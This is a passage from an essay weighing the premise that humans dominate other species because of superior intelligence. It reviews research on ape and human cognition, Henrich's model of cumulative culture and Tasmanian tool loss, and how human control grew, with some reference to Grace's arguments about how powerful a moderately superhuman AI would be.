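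Counting only neurons in the cortex puts humans back above elephants, but choosing that measure because humans come out ahead would be circular. Independent support comes from studies cited by Cantlon and Piantadosi, in which the number of cortical neurons helps to predict how well a species can suppress an impulsive response or judge quantities precisely. Even so, elephants do very well on tests of self-control, alongside apes and dolphins. Crows and ravens have small brains but perform much like monkeys and apes on many tasks, which Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute to their densely packed neurons. Brain size and the number, density and location of neurons all seem to matter, and no one has shown how to combine them into a single scale for all species.

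The human brain also has no obviously new part. Most regions of the cortex are larger in humans than in other primates. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control, also seems to have grown mainly by scaling up, though researchers once thought it was a special case. A scaled-up brain could still be wired differently, and counting neurons would not show that.

Researchers who study brain wiring often compare chimpanzees with one another. A 2025 paper, *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)*, used scans of 49 chimpanzees to relate the fibres joining the two halves of the brain to age, handedness and average score on thirteen tasks from the primate battery. Nine of the tasks were physical and four were social, and the social tasks did not include social learning, where children had been furthest ahead. Work like this may explain why some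 chimpanzees outscore others. The gap between chimpanzees and humans could have quite different causes, as Cantlon and Piantadosi caution about intelligence in general.

### Darwin's mistake

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the mental difference between humans and other animals was "one of degree and not of kind". Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that he was wrong. In their view, many animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as one thing being bigger than another, but only humans reason about relations between relations. Preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. A nest doesn't look like a doghouse, so the children must be comparing their roles.

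Animals seem to pass some tests of this ability. In a matching task, an animal that sees a pair of identical objects, AA, has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. If the sample is a mixed pair, it has to choose a mixed pair. Orangutans, a gorilla and baboons have passed versions of this task. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass without any concept of sameness, just by choosing the display that is about as varied as the sample.

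They support this with an experiment on two baboons and two people. Both species learned to match displays of sixteen icons by whether the icons were all alike or all different. When the experimenters cut the sample display to two icons, the people were hardly affected. The baboons still did well when the icons were the same but fell to chance when they were different.

Entropy, a measure of variety from information theory, can explain the result. A display of *n* different icons has an entropy of log<sub>2</sub>*n* bits, so sixteen different icons have 4 bits and two have only 1. A display of identical icons has 0 bits, however many icons it contains. An animal relying on variety would easily tell 4 bits from 0 but could confuse 1 with 0, so it would make mistakes on exactly the trials where the baboons did. A person who understands "same" and "different" as categories doesn't have this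 difficulty. Two baboons are a small sample, but Penn and colleagues report similar evidence from other experiments, in which pigeons and baboons found it much easier to tell "same" from "different" with sixteen items than with two.

They make the same argument about social life. They find no evidence that any animal understands how being a grandmother is related to being a mother, though a monkey may learn which animals spend time together. They also doubt that other animals can reason about unobservable causes, such as gravity or another animal's beliefs. They think the ability to reason about relations between relations is necessary, but not sufficient, for the full development of language, complex causal reasoning and the understanding of other minds in humans.

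Penn and colleagues disagree with Darwin less than their title suggests. They accept that all biological differences are ultimately matters of degree and that the human ability evolved through ordinary, mostly gradual steps. They use "discontinuity" to mean a large gap in what living species can do. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a reply published alongside their article, contends that the gap looks like a break only because all the closely related hominids have died out. It also calls it premature to conclude that a single trait explains the whole gap.

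Training might narrow the gap. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals may develop more advanced relational thought if researchers give them the experiences that lead to it in children. Chimpanzees that have learned symbols for "same" and "different" get better at comparing relations, and so do children under four when given the words. But better scores on a matching task will not persuade anyone who thinks animals pass it by judging variety. A more convincing test would use relations that look nothing alike, as in the nest and doghouse example.

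If Penn and colleagues are right, saying that humans are "more intelligent" than chimpanzees mostly means that humans have an ability chimpanzees lack. An ape with a better memory would not be much closer to having it. This is still a difference in individual intelligence, but it can't be measured on a continuous scale from mouse to physicist.

### Shared intentionality

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who worked on the 2007 study with Herrmann, thinks the crucial difference is social. He calls it shared intentionality, the ability to form a goal with someone else and understand it as something "we" are doing. Discover's *The long journey to complex thought* outlines how he thinks it evolved. Human ancestors began to gather food in small groups, and to do this efficiently they used gestures such as pointing to direct one another's attention to what mattered for their shared goal. Larger-scale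 cooperation came later, as the groups grew. Children still learn to point before they speak.

On this account, small children use their social skills to learn everything else, starting with a language, then practical skills from people who already have them, and in many societies writing and mathematics. In a 2003 passage that Penn and colleagues quote, Tomasello and his colleague Hannes Rakoczy predicted from this that if a child somehow grew up alone on a desert island, its adult cognitive skills "would not differ very much" from those of other great apes.

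Nobody could ethically test this prediction. Tomasello and Rakoczy expect the islander to lack most of the distinctively human ways of thinking, as well as learned knowledge such as physics. If they are right, individual intelligence, measured as what a mind achieves without help, would be nearly the same in humans and chimpanzees. The islander would still have been born with a human talent for learning from others, but would have had nobody to learn from. Calling humans "more intelligent" would therefore mean something like saying that they are better equipped to become intelligent in the company of others.

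Penn and colleagues disagree, because they think the gap is too deep for language or culture alone to explain. Apes that receive more direct teaching than a human child still do not develop a child's abilities, which gives this view some support because it shows that social contact and teaching are not enough. Tomasello can reply that these apes lack the social skills needed to benefit from the teaching.

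Understanding other minds no longer neatly separates humans from apes, although sharing goals still might. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees look towards the place where somebody wrongly believes an object to be, even when they know it has gone. They also direct information to group members who lack it.

Dogs are a problem for any purely social explanation. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. Dogs presumably read people well because people bred them to live in human society. But that skill has not led dogs to language or technology, so it needs to be combined with something else, perhaps the ability to retain and build on what others teach.

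Other critics doubt that the important difference is inside the head. In a reply to Penn and colleagues, the psychologist Louise Barrett suggests that humans may outstrip other species because of how they use the elaborate structures they build in the world. Lupyan's reply, *Taking symbols for granted?*, asks whether external symbol systems produce the discontinuity.

### Information capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi reject both a single reasoning ability and a special social skill as explanations for the difference between human and ape minds. They call such explanations "silver bullets" and point out that researchers keep proposing different ones, which cannot all be right. They propose instead that all animals have information capacity and humans have more of it. They define this as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its systems, such as memory,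 attention and learning. If genetic changes increased this capacity throughout the human brain, people would get better at many things at once.

Some of the best evidence that humans learn faster in general comes from tasks that don't require language or social skills. In one experiment, the subject sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Monkeys needed about 3,500 trials to reach 90% accuracy and chimpanzees about 2,200. Children aged three to five needed about 200 and six-year-olds about 100. Evolution is very unlikely to have prepared humans specially for wooden blocks, so the difference suggests faster learning in general. However, the children had language and could have put the rule into words, which may have helped them.

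The 2007 battery also provides some support. On a separate measure, the children were better than either ape species at holding back a response. So although the toddlers only tied with chimpanzees on physical tasks, they were already ahead in a general ability that is useful in almost any task.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also have to explain how expanding existing capacities could produce abilities that look new. They point out that some patterns exist only across several items. A learner who can hold just three letters at a time can't see the repetition in ABAB, because three letters contain AB only once. A learner who can hold four can find the rule and extend it indefinitely. An analogy also has four parts, such as dog, doghouse, bird and nest, so a small increase in memory might give a species its first grasp of the relations that Penn and colleagues consider uniquely human.

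Language might work the same way. In one study, a bonobo and a child learned from infancy to communicate with a keyboard of symbols. During nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.9 meaningful units to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it produced. It could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", so it had some grasp of word order. It had trouble with requests for two things at once, such as the peas and the sweet potatoes. Cantlon and Piantadosi interpret this as a limit on memory.

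They find a parallel in the theory of computation. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of its input, it can recognise only regular languages, the simplest class of patterns. It cannot check that a string has some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, because that requires keeping count. If memory grows slightly faster, the computer can recognise some harder patterns. But the theorem is about how memory grows as inputs get longer, and human and chimpanzee brains each have a fixed size. The theorem therefore illustrates how a difference in quantity can become a difference in kind, but doesn't prove that this happened in human evolution.

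Penn and colleagues think it unlikely that a larger brain alone gave humans the ability to reason about relations. One of them, Holyoak, had helped develop LISA, a computer model of how a network of neurons could do this. To represent that John loves Mary, the model has to keep a role, such as "lover", separate from the person who fills it while still connecting the two. This proved hard to build, and they infer that human brains must also differ from ape brains in ways other than size. Cantlon and Piantadosi can point to modern neural networks, which succeed through scale at many tasks where systems with carefully designed representations stopped making progress, though they note that researchers dispute whether those networks reason as people do.

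The social-learning results are harder for the capacity theory to explain. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that an ape can do whatever a child can until the child is about three, yet the children in the 2007 study were two and a half and already far better than apes at copying a solution. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that learning by watching takes more capacity than trial and error, because the learner has to keep up with somebody else's pace. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that researchers have rarely compared the two kinds of learning across species.

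They also acknowledge that information capacity is difficult to measure directly. But the theory becomes circular if a species' failure on a task is the only evidence that it lacked the capacity. The chimpanzee that remembered more than seven boxes could hold more than enough items to find a four-part pattern. So if the theory is right, capacity must depend on how well an animal can combine items in memory, as well as how many it can hold.

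If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, humans are "more intelligent" than apes in the most literal sense, because they have more of a capacity that apes share. This version of the premise would best support extending the comparison to machines. Individual humans would still not be self-sufficient, because even a child with a large capacity has to get words and number symbols from other people. Cantlon and Piantadosi regard their theory as compatible with versions of the cultural intelligence hypothesis in which humans evolved better learning and memory.

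## How shared knowledge made humans capable

Some anthropologists give learning from other people a much larger role than Cantlon and Piantadosi do. They argue that most of what humans can do comes from knowledge that earlier people worked out and passed on, so comparing one human brain with one ape brain leaves out most of the explanation.

### A Stone Age genius and a modern American

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence living in the United States today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Grace accepts that much of Bob's power probably came from intelligence, but from the intelligence of Alice and the people who lived between them. Bob can also coordinate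 with others through banks and instant messaging, while Alice might at best have an occasional meeting of several tribes.

Grace infers that human-level intelligence by itself achieves almost nothing: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." If an AI were only as clever as a person and had no access to what people have learned, we should not expect it to do much better than Alice.

Grace makes a similar point about AI systems somewhat cleverer than people. She thinks many writers imagine such systems quickly producing better technology than humanity has. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though one of them was the exceptionally intelligent mathematician John von Neumann. Anyone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to outdo such a project is comparing the AI with one person instead of a hundred thousand.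 Grace allows for exceptions in fields where few people work, or where progress depends heavily on the most capable people.

An 1854 expedition shows how little clever adults can do without the right knowledge. Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 Americans into the rainforest of Darien in Panama, ignoring advice from the Cuna people who lived there. His men were experienced frontiersmen, but when their fishhook broke they could not make another that worked. They also failed to make usable spears and canoes, and ate plants and animals that poisoned them. Six died before a British party with Cuna guides rescued the rest. The Cuna, whose brains were no better than those of Strain's men, had lived well in the same forest for centuries.

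Monkeys also lived well there with much smaller brains, because their bodies and instincts suited the forest. Strain's expedition is better evidence about differences between human groups than about differences between humans and apes, and the same is true of the comparison between Alice and Bob. A chimpanzee raised in Bob's town would have the same schools and libraries nearby but get very little from them. So we also need to know why knowledge builds up in human populations.

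### The collective brain

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique built up over generations until no one could have invented it alone. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) explain it with the idea of a collective brain, a population whose size and connections determine how fast it innovates.

The process starts with copying. People learn most of their skills and beliefs from others, and they prefer to learn from those who seem skilled or successful. Their copies vary because they make mistakes, have lucky accidents and occasionally experiment. Later learners tend to keep the versions that work, even if nobody understands why. Traditional cooks in the Americas, for example, added wood ash to maize. The alkali in the ash releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents the disease pellagra, but when researchers asked about the ash, people said it was just their custom.

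New ideas come mostly from combining old ones. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, as with calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. They take this as a sign that the necessary ideas were already circulating and that no single genius was essential. But the people who discovered calculus were exceptional mathematicians, so their example shows that the world did not need Newton in particular, not that it could have done without anyone like him.

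A larger population has more people who might hit on a new combination and is less likely to lose a rare skill when the few who have it die. Connections between groups help for the same reasons, and so does variety in what people know. But Henrich and Muthukrishna think a population can be too well connected. If everyone can see everyone else's work, they may all adopt an early solution before anyone has time to develop a better one. Electric cars made up more than a third of American car production in 1900, but after Henry Ford's Model T beat them on price and range, they largely vanished for a century.

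Some evidence comes from American patents. In the two decades after a railway reached a county, patenting per person there doubled. After the United States restricted immigration from Eastern and Southern Europe in 1924, patenting fell by two-thirds in the 36 fields to which Eastern Europeans had contributed, and native-born Americans produced 62% fewer patents. Railways also bring customers and investors, so the exchange of ideas may not explain all of the increase in patenting. The fall in patents by native-born inventors is stronger evidence, because they had lost collaborators and sources of ideas while their own brains stayed the same.

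The products of a collective brain also change what people can do on their own. Some societies traditionally counted "1, 2, 3, many". A primary-school child who has learned modern numerals and fractions can solve problems that the cleverest people in such a society could not have solved. In the wealthiest countries, scores on tests of abstract problem-solving have risen a lot over the last century, even on tests that psychologists had thought were free of cultural influence.

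Judging by fossil skulls, human brains stopped growing at least 200,000 years ago, so farming, writing and spaceflight all came without any increase in brain size. This gives the collective explanation some support. Before that, the brains of human ancestors gained about 56 billion neurons over roughly two million years. Henrich and Muthukrishna think natural selection favoured this growth more because it helped individuals learn from others and pass on what they knew than because it helped them solve problems alone.

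### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned part of this explanation into a mathematical model. In each generation, *N* learners try to copy whoever is best at some skill, such as making fishing nets. Most of them end up worse than the person they copied, but a few end up better through luck or a useful mistake. Henrich describes their results with a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. Two quantities determine the outcome for any given *N*:

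- *a* is the copying loss, meaning how far the peak of the curve falls below the skill of the person everyone copied.
- *b* is the spread of the learners' results.

The formula for progress follows in two steps. In a Gumbel distribution, the best of *N* results lies on average *b*(0.577 + ln *N*) above the peak, where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The next generation copies this best person, so its own peak lies *a* below that level. The curve keeps its shape, so the mean moves as far as the peak does. The change in mean skill per generation is therefore

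−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*).

If this is positive, the skill improves from one generation to the next, and if it is negative, the skill decays. Setting it to zero and solving for *N* gives the critical population, the number of learners needed just to maintain the skill:

*N*\* = exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577).

The table applies both formulas to an easier skill, with *a*/*b* = 6, and a harder one, with *a*/*b* = 8.

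| Skill | Critical population | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (*a*/*b* = 6) | about 227 | +2.87*b* | +1.48*b* |
| Harder (*a*/*b* = 8) | about 1,674 | +0.87*b* | −0.52*b* |

When the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people keep improving at the easier skill, though more slowly, but begin to lose the harder one. The rate of progress depends on the logarithm of the population, *N*, so multiplying *N* by ten adds only 2.3*b* to the rate. Difficulty has a much stronger effect on the critical population, which grows by a factor of about 2.7 each time *a*/*b* rises by 1.

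Variation in learners' results helps in this model because learners who make many different mistakes, rather than all making the same one, will occasionally produce an improvement that the next generation can copy.

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there about 34,000 years ago, when a land bridge still joined it to Australia, and rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Archaeologists at Rocky Cape in Tasmania found one bone tool for every three stone tools in deposits 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in deposits 4,000 years old, after which bone tools disappear from the record.

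Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He leaves out children, older adults and the sex that did not practise a given skill, and estimates that 800 to 1,000 people could have learned it. That many people could sustain the easier skill in the table but not the harder one. He sees the same pattern in Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer but people lost bone tools and probably fitted winter clothing.

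Henrich doubts that the Tasmanians gave up tools because they no longer needed them. The people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar and equally harsh maritime climate and had a population at least twice as large, kept fishing nets, barbed spears, bows and sewn skins. He is less certain about fishing, which he thinks Tasmanians abandoned around 3,800 years ago. One archaeologist has argued that the older fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished.

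### Tests on islands and in laboratories

In 2010 the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd used written descriptions to compare the tools that ten Pacific societies had for fishing and gathering shellfish. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tools, and tools with more parts. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Contact with other islands also seemed to help, since Tonga had 55 kinds and the more isolated Manus, with a population not much smaller, had 28. The Trobriand Islands were an exception, with only 19 kinds despite having 8,000 people and plenty of contact. Ten societies are too few to rule out other causes, and good fishing tools may have allowed some populations to grow large.

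In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found a similar pattern among 40 farming and herding peoples. Larger populations had more kinds of tools for getting food, and their tools were more complex.

An experiment can fix group size in advance, which removes the doubt about cause and effect. Maxime Derex and colleagues did this in 2013 with a computer game for groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people. They showed every group how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net that earned more. Over many rounds, the players made their own versions and could see how well others in their group had done and copy them. Larger groups improved their tools more often and were more likely to keep making both. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), by Henrich, Boyd, Derex and colleagues, points out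 that small groups were much more likely to fall back on the arrowhead and permanently lose the ability to make the net. This is a small-scale version of what Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania, though it took only minutes and used a task the experimenters designed.

Muthukrishna and colleagues kept the number of participants constant and varied how many people each could learn from. Successive generations of participants learned to tie rock-climbing knots or to reproduce a complex picture with photo-editing software. Both conditions had naturally gifted participants, but only participants with more teachers improved on the previous generation's best work. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that in the final generation, the worst performer with more teachers did better than the best performer with fewer.

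Having more people to learn from does not always help. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four people from the previous generation. The planes flew further over the generations when participants saw one person's work, but not when they saw the work of two or four. People who worked alone improved about as much as those who saw one person's work, so trial and error may have produced most of the gains. Participants who saw more people's work had access to better planes, but an exploratory analysis suggested that seeing so many overloaded their working memory and made it harder to pick out what to copy. If so, individual capacity limits how much a person can gain from a large population.

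### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected using models like Henrich's to explain the archaeological record in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They found no archaeological evidence that modern human behaviour emerged when populations were growing, and thought the Tasmanian record conflicted with the models, according to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016). Henrich and colleagues published a reply that year.

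Part of the disagreement is about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues argued that the link between population and skill disappears if children learn only from their parents, or if everybody simply copies the majority. The reply pointed to a version of the model that Henrich had already published, in which learners copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise. The change in mean skill is then

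*p*[−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)].

Copying parents makes *p* smaller and slows the change, but the critical population stays the same unless *p* is zero. Field studies suggest that *p* is above zero, so the reply is convincing on this point. Aka foragers in central Africa say they learned most skills from a parent, but young men learn elephant hunting from great hunters, and the Aka have recently taken up the crossbow, which they can't have inherited from their ancestors.

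The evidence from living and recent societies is less conclusive. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) quotes Collard and his colleagues as saying that more than two-thirds of the tests so far do not support the population hypothesis. Several surveys of hunter-gatherers found that the risk of running out of food predicts tool complexity better than population density does. People who face frequent shortages may need more specialised equipment.

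Henrich and colleagues reply that these surveys counted the wrong population. The theory concerns everyone who shares information, so a band of 200 people with many friends in neighbouring bands is part of a much larger population. This objection is reasonable, but few researchers have measured who shares information with whom. Until they do, the objection could explain away almost any negative result. Collard also helped find the positive result for farmers and herders, so he does not reject the hypothesis for every kind of society.

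Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, suggests a way to reconcile some of these findings. In Henrich's model, each learner can find and copy the most skilled person in the whole population. Baldini divided the population into parts and gave each learner a network of realistic size. Under a wide range of conditions, population size then had little effect on the level of skill. The number of people each learner could observe and how accurately they copied mattered more. This would explain why population size often predicts tools poorly even if shared knowledge is essential.

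The two sides also disagree about whether isolated groups lose complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues doubted it, arguing that fading knowledge would make a tool less efficient but not eliminate it. Henrich and colleagues answer that forgetting how to make bowstrings would make a bow useless, not just less efficient. They also cite a study of weavers in Tonga who were learning a difficult technique. The researcher estimated *a* and *b* from the weavers' work and found that a loss of skill was quite plausible if the teachers weren't good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact and were reconstructing it from a tattered museum specimen.

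The Tasmanian evidence is still disputed. According to a review cited in the paper-plane study, Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but kept making more complex things, including clothes and canoes. Henrich had described the same clothes as wallaby skins tied on with scraps, and the canoes as crude rafts. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said the theory depended little on this one example.

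Vaesen and colleagues dispute whether population size accounts for changes in culture at particular times and places. Whichever side is right, a Tasmanian or a Londoner would still depend on inherited knowledge, so the dispute gives little support to the idea that individual brilliance explains human technology.

### What other animals can learn but not invent

Chimpanzees also learn from one another, but their technology has never built up as human technology has. To find out why, Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) gave the same kind of puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four. The box had three stages, each of which required solving the one before. Sliding a door gave a small reward, pressing a button as well gave a better one, and turning a dial after that gave the best. The animals got food and the children got stickers.

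After 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four more the second. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours. The children had only two and a half hours, but in five of their eight groups at least two children reached the third stage. They told and showed one another what to do, copied one another and gave away some of their stickers. Children who received more of this help tended to get further. The chimpanzees and capuchins mostly worked for themselves, and neither species taught.

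In the box experiment, knowledge failed to accumulate among animals that had every chance to watch one another, so living in a group isn't enough. It is less clear which of the children's advantages was decisive. They could talk, so one child could pass on a solution in a second by saying "push that button." The task also differed from inventing a bow or a canoe, because the researchers had chosen the steps in advance and one determined child could have worked through all three alone.

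Two experiments in 2024 tested more directly whether animals can learn something they fail to invent. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues worked with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball inside and push the drawer shut. None of them worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and over the next three months 14 others learned the skill.

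Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box in which they had to push aside a blue tab and then a red one to reach sugar solution. Bees left to themselves did not solve it in up to 24 days. The researchers could train demonstrator bees only by temporarily rewarding the first step. But five of the 15 bees that spent time with a demonstrator learned the whole sequence without any reward for the first step alone.

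Before these experiments, many researchers thought that only humans could learn from others what they could not work out for themselves. The results make this view hard to defend, at least if three months of failure is enough to show that the animals could not invent the technique themselves. But in both cases humans invented the technique, and none of the animals went on to improve it. A population that can pass on difficult techniques still needs someone to discover each one.

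Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman proposed in 2024 that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, not because it is cumulative. They accept that other animals' traditions also build up over generations, but think these soon reach a limit, while human culture can keep expanding into new kinds of behaviour. This may be because people can hold long sequences of steps in mind, with smaller goals nested inside larger ones. Even making breakfast for a family involves several such goals. On their account, ape culture is limited partly by what an individual ape can plan.

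### Why accumulation needs capable individuals

Defenders of the second species argument can use this to answer Grace. They can agree that Bob owes nearly everything to his society, but add that apes have no such society because individual apes lack the abilities to build one. On this view, human intelligence became powerful through shared knowledge, so the two explanations don't compete.

Henrich's model is compatible with this reply. He assumes that all human populations have the same cognitive abilities, which lets him study the effect of population size by itself. The assumption is reasonable for comparing Tasmania with Australia, but it means the model cannot show whether cognitive abilities matter in comparisons between species. The formula does suggest that they matter a great deal, because *a* and *b* depend partly on the learners' minds.

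As an invented example, suppose chimpanzees copy a certain skill so badly that *a*/*b* is 15. They would need about 1.8 million learners to maintain it, thousands of times more than any chimpanzee community contains. If they copied well enough to bring the ratio down to 6, about 227 would be enough. Bringing more chimpanzees together would help very little unless each one became a better learner. In the 2007 study, toddlers did far better than chimpanzees at social learning, which suggests that the real difference in copying is large.

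The psychologist Steven Pinker developed a fuller version of the reply in 2010, using an idea from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. He argues that humans evolved to occupy a "cognitive niche". Plants and animals evolve defences such as poisons, shells and speed over many generations, but humans can overcome these defences within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect to devise traps, weapons and ways to cook poisonous plants. Language lets people share such discoveries easily, and cooperation gives them a motive to share. Pinker thinks that intelligence, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more useful. For example, people with useful knowledge had more to gain from language, which let them trade what they knew for what others knew.

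Boyd, Henrich and Peter Richerson replied in 2011 that humans occupy a "cultural niche" instead. They pointed to lost explorers who had plenty of intelligence, language and motivation to cooperate, but still could not work out how to live where local people thrived. Henrich and Muthukrishna illustrate the view they reject with Pinker's earlier description of an inventor who "knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity".

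The disagreement is partly about how well people understood what they were inventing. Adding wood ash to maize supports the cultural niche view, since cooks could keep the recipe without knowing anything about niacin. Pinker's view better explains the atomic bomb, which nobody could have invented by copying their most successful neighbour and making lucky mistakes. The physicists needed both inherited theories and the ability to reason with them. Understanding probably contributes more to modern technology than it did to most forager technology, which would make individual reasoning more important now than when humans and apes diverged.

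So there may be no good answer to how much of human power came from individual intelligence and how much from culture, just as there is none to how much of a rectangle's area is due to its length. We can still say what explains a particular difference. Accumulated knowledge explains nearly all of the difference between Alice and Bob, whose individual abilities are similar. The difference between Bob and a chimpanzee also depends on what Bob was born able to learn.

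The defender's reply does not fully answer Grace's objection, because her main concern is what an AI would gain by being cleverer than one person. An AI would not have to start where Alice did, since it could read much of what humanity has written. But Grace notes that people also learn by copying habits and working with others, and that a factory embodies knowledge its owner may never have seen written down. Henrich and Muthukrishna similarly note that countries rarely succeed with a new product unless they already make related ones, perhaps because workers learn some skills only by practising alongside experts.

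Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at both absorbing this shared knowledge and coordinating. If so, she says, correcting the usual story about individual intelligence may make little difference to who ends up more powerful. But it changes what we should expect from a single system moderately cleverer than people. Grace expects such a system to sell its work into the shared stock of knowledge, as most workers do now, rather than build up a private stock. Even if it were twice as clever as any human, its technology would not be twice as good. At most, it could buy more of the technology everyone else uses, provided that people paid it and let it spend the money. Humans could also use its discoveries, whereas chimpanzees cannot read ours.

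## Whether intelligence or organisation brings control

The first premise of the second species argument is that humans dominate other species primarily because of their superior cognitive abilities. The evidence on how humans became capable does not settle whether this is true, because a species could know a great deal without controlling others. We can also ask whether human power grew when human brains did, whether cleverer animals generally control less clever ones, and whether cleverer people control other people.

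### The growth of human control

Human brains kept evolving in shape after they had stopped getting bigger. Skulls gradually became rounder until some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, which may reflect some reorganisation of the brain. Researchers have found no comparable change since then, but people's power over other species has grown enormously.

| When | Change in human life | Effect on other species | What organisation added |
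|---|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 to 10,000 years ago | Foragers spread through Australia and the Americas | Most of the largest mammals there died out | Group hunting, norms for sharing meat |
| From about 11,000 years ago | Farming | People bred animals and cleared land for crops | Ownership of herds, fields and stored food |
| From about 5,000 years ago | States | Rulers had predators hunted down and forests reserved | Taxes, armies, laws and written records |
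| From about 250 years ago | Industry | People could empty a whole continent of a species within decades | Companies, railways and world markets |

Foragers wiped out many large animals before anyone farmed or lived in a state. Australia lost nearly nine in ten of its genera of mammals weighing more than 44 kilograms, mostly by about 40,000 years ago. North America lost about seven in ten around the end of the last ice age. Africa, where animals had lived alongside human ancestors for millions of years, lost only about one in five.

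Researchers still argue about how much of this was due to climate, but islands provide some evidence that it was not the only cause. Ground sloths survived in the Caribbean for thousands of years after they vanished from the American mainland, and died out around the time people arrived. Mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago. The island animals lived through the same global warming as their mainland relatives.

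The foragers did this without a government, which limits how much of human dominance we can credit to institutions. They did have institutions in the broad sense, since a hunting band needs norms about who takes part and who gets the meat. But wolves and lions also hunt in groups, and mammoths had long survived them, so the foragers' weapons and planning must have made a large difference.

However, people can cause an extinction without being in control of it. Suppose a population of 10,000 mammoths would grow by 3% a year if left alone, and hunters kill 4% a year (the numbers are invented). The population then shrinks by 1% a year and falls to 100 after about 460 years. Someone who hunted for thirty years would see it fall by only about a quarter. Even if some hunters noticed and wanted to stop the decline, sparing the mammoths they met probably wouldn't have been enough, because they would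 also have had to persuade every other band in the region to do the same.

Farming gave people more deliberate control, because a herder decides which animals breed. It also depended on rules, because there is little point in keeping breeding stock if neighbours can eat it. People began to farm independently in several parts of the world, including south-west Asia, China, Mexico and New Guinea, all within a few thousand years of the end of the ice age. The ancestors of these peoples had separated tens of thousands of years earlier, so a recent change in the brain is an unlikely explanation. A warmer, steadier climate and knowledge about plants passed down over generations are more plausible. Today livestock weigh about fourteen times as much as all wild mammals, according to a 2018 estimate by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo.

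States could plan to wipe out a species. In 1281 Edward I of England ordered a knight, Peter Corbet, to destroy all the wolves in several western counties, and wolves had disappeared from England by about 1500. States also let a few people control millions of others who were just as intelligent.

The near-extinction of the American bison shows how industry added to people's power over other animals. People had hunted bison for more than ten thousand years, and tens of millions were still alive in 1800. In the 1870s, railways crossed the plains and tanners learned to turn bison hides into industrial leather. By the late 1880s, fewer than about a thousand bison remained. The hunters had better rifles than their predecessors, but they also had a large market for the hides and railways to ship them.

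Brains changed little over this whole period, so they cannot explain why control grew when it did, though they could still have been necessary for that growth. Similarly, a house fire needs oxygen, but the oxygen does not explain why the fire started on a particular day.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a better test than gorillas of whether brain size brings control, because Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans in Europe for a few thousand years. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa still get between 1% and 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

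Bostrom attributes the Neanderthals' defeat to human planning, but the size of Neanderthal brains is no evidence that Neanderthals planned badly. Their brains may have differed from ours in other ways. In 2022 researchers found that the usual modern version of the gene TKTL1 produces more of the cells that give rise to neurons in the cortex than the Neanderthal version does. Other researchers then pointed out that a few living people carry the Neanderthal version, apparently without obvious ill effect.

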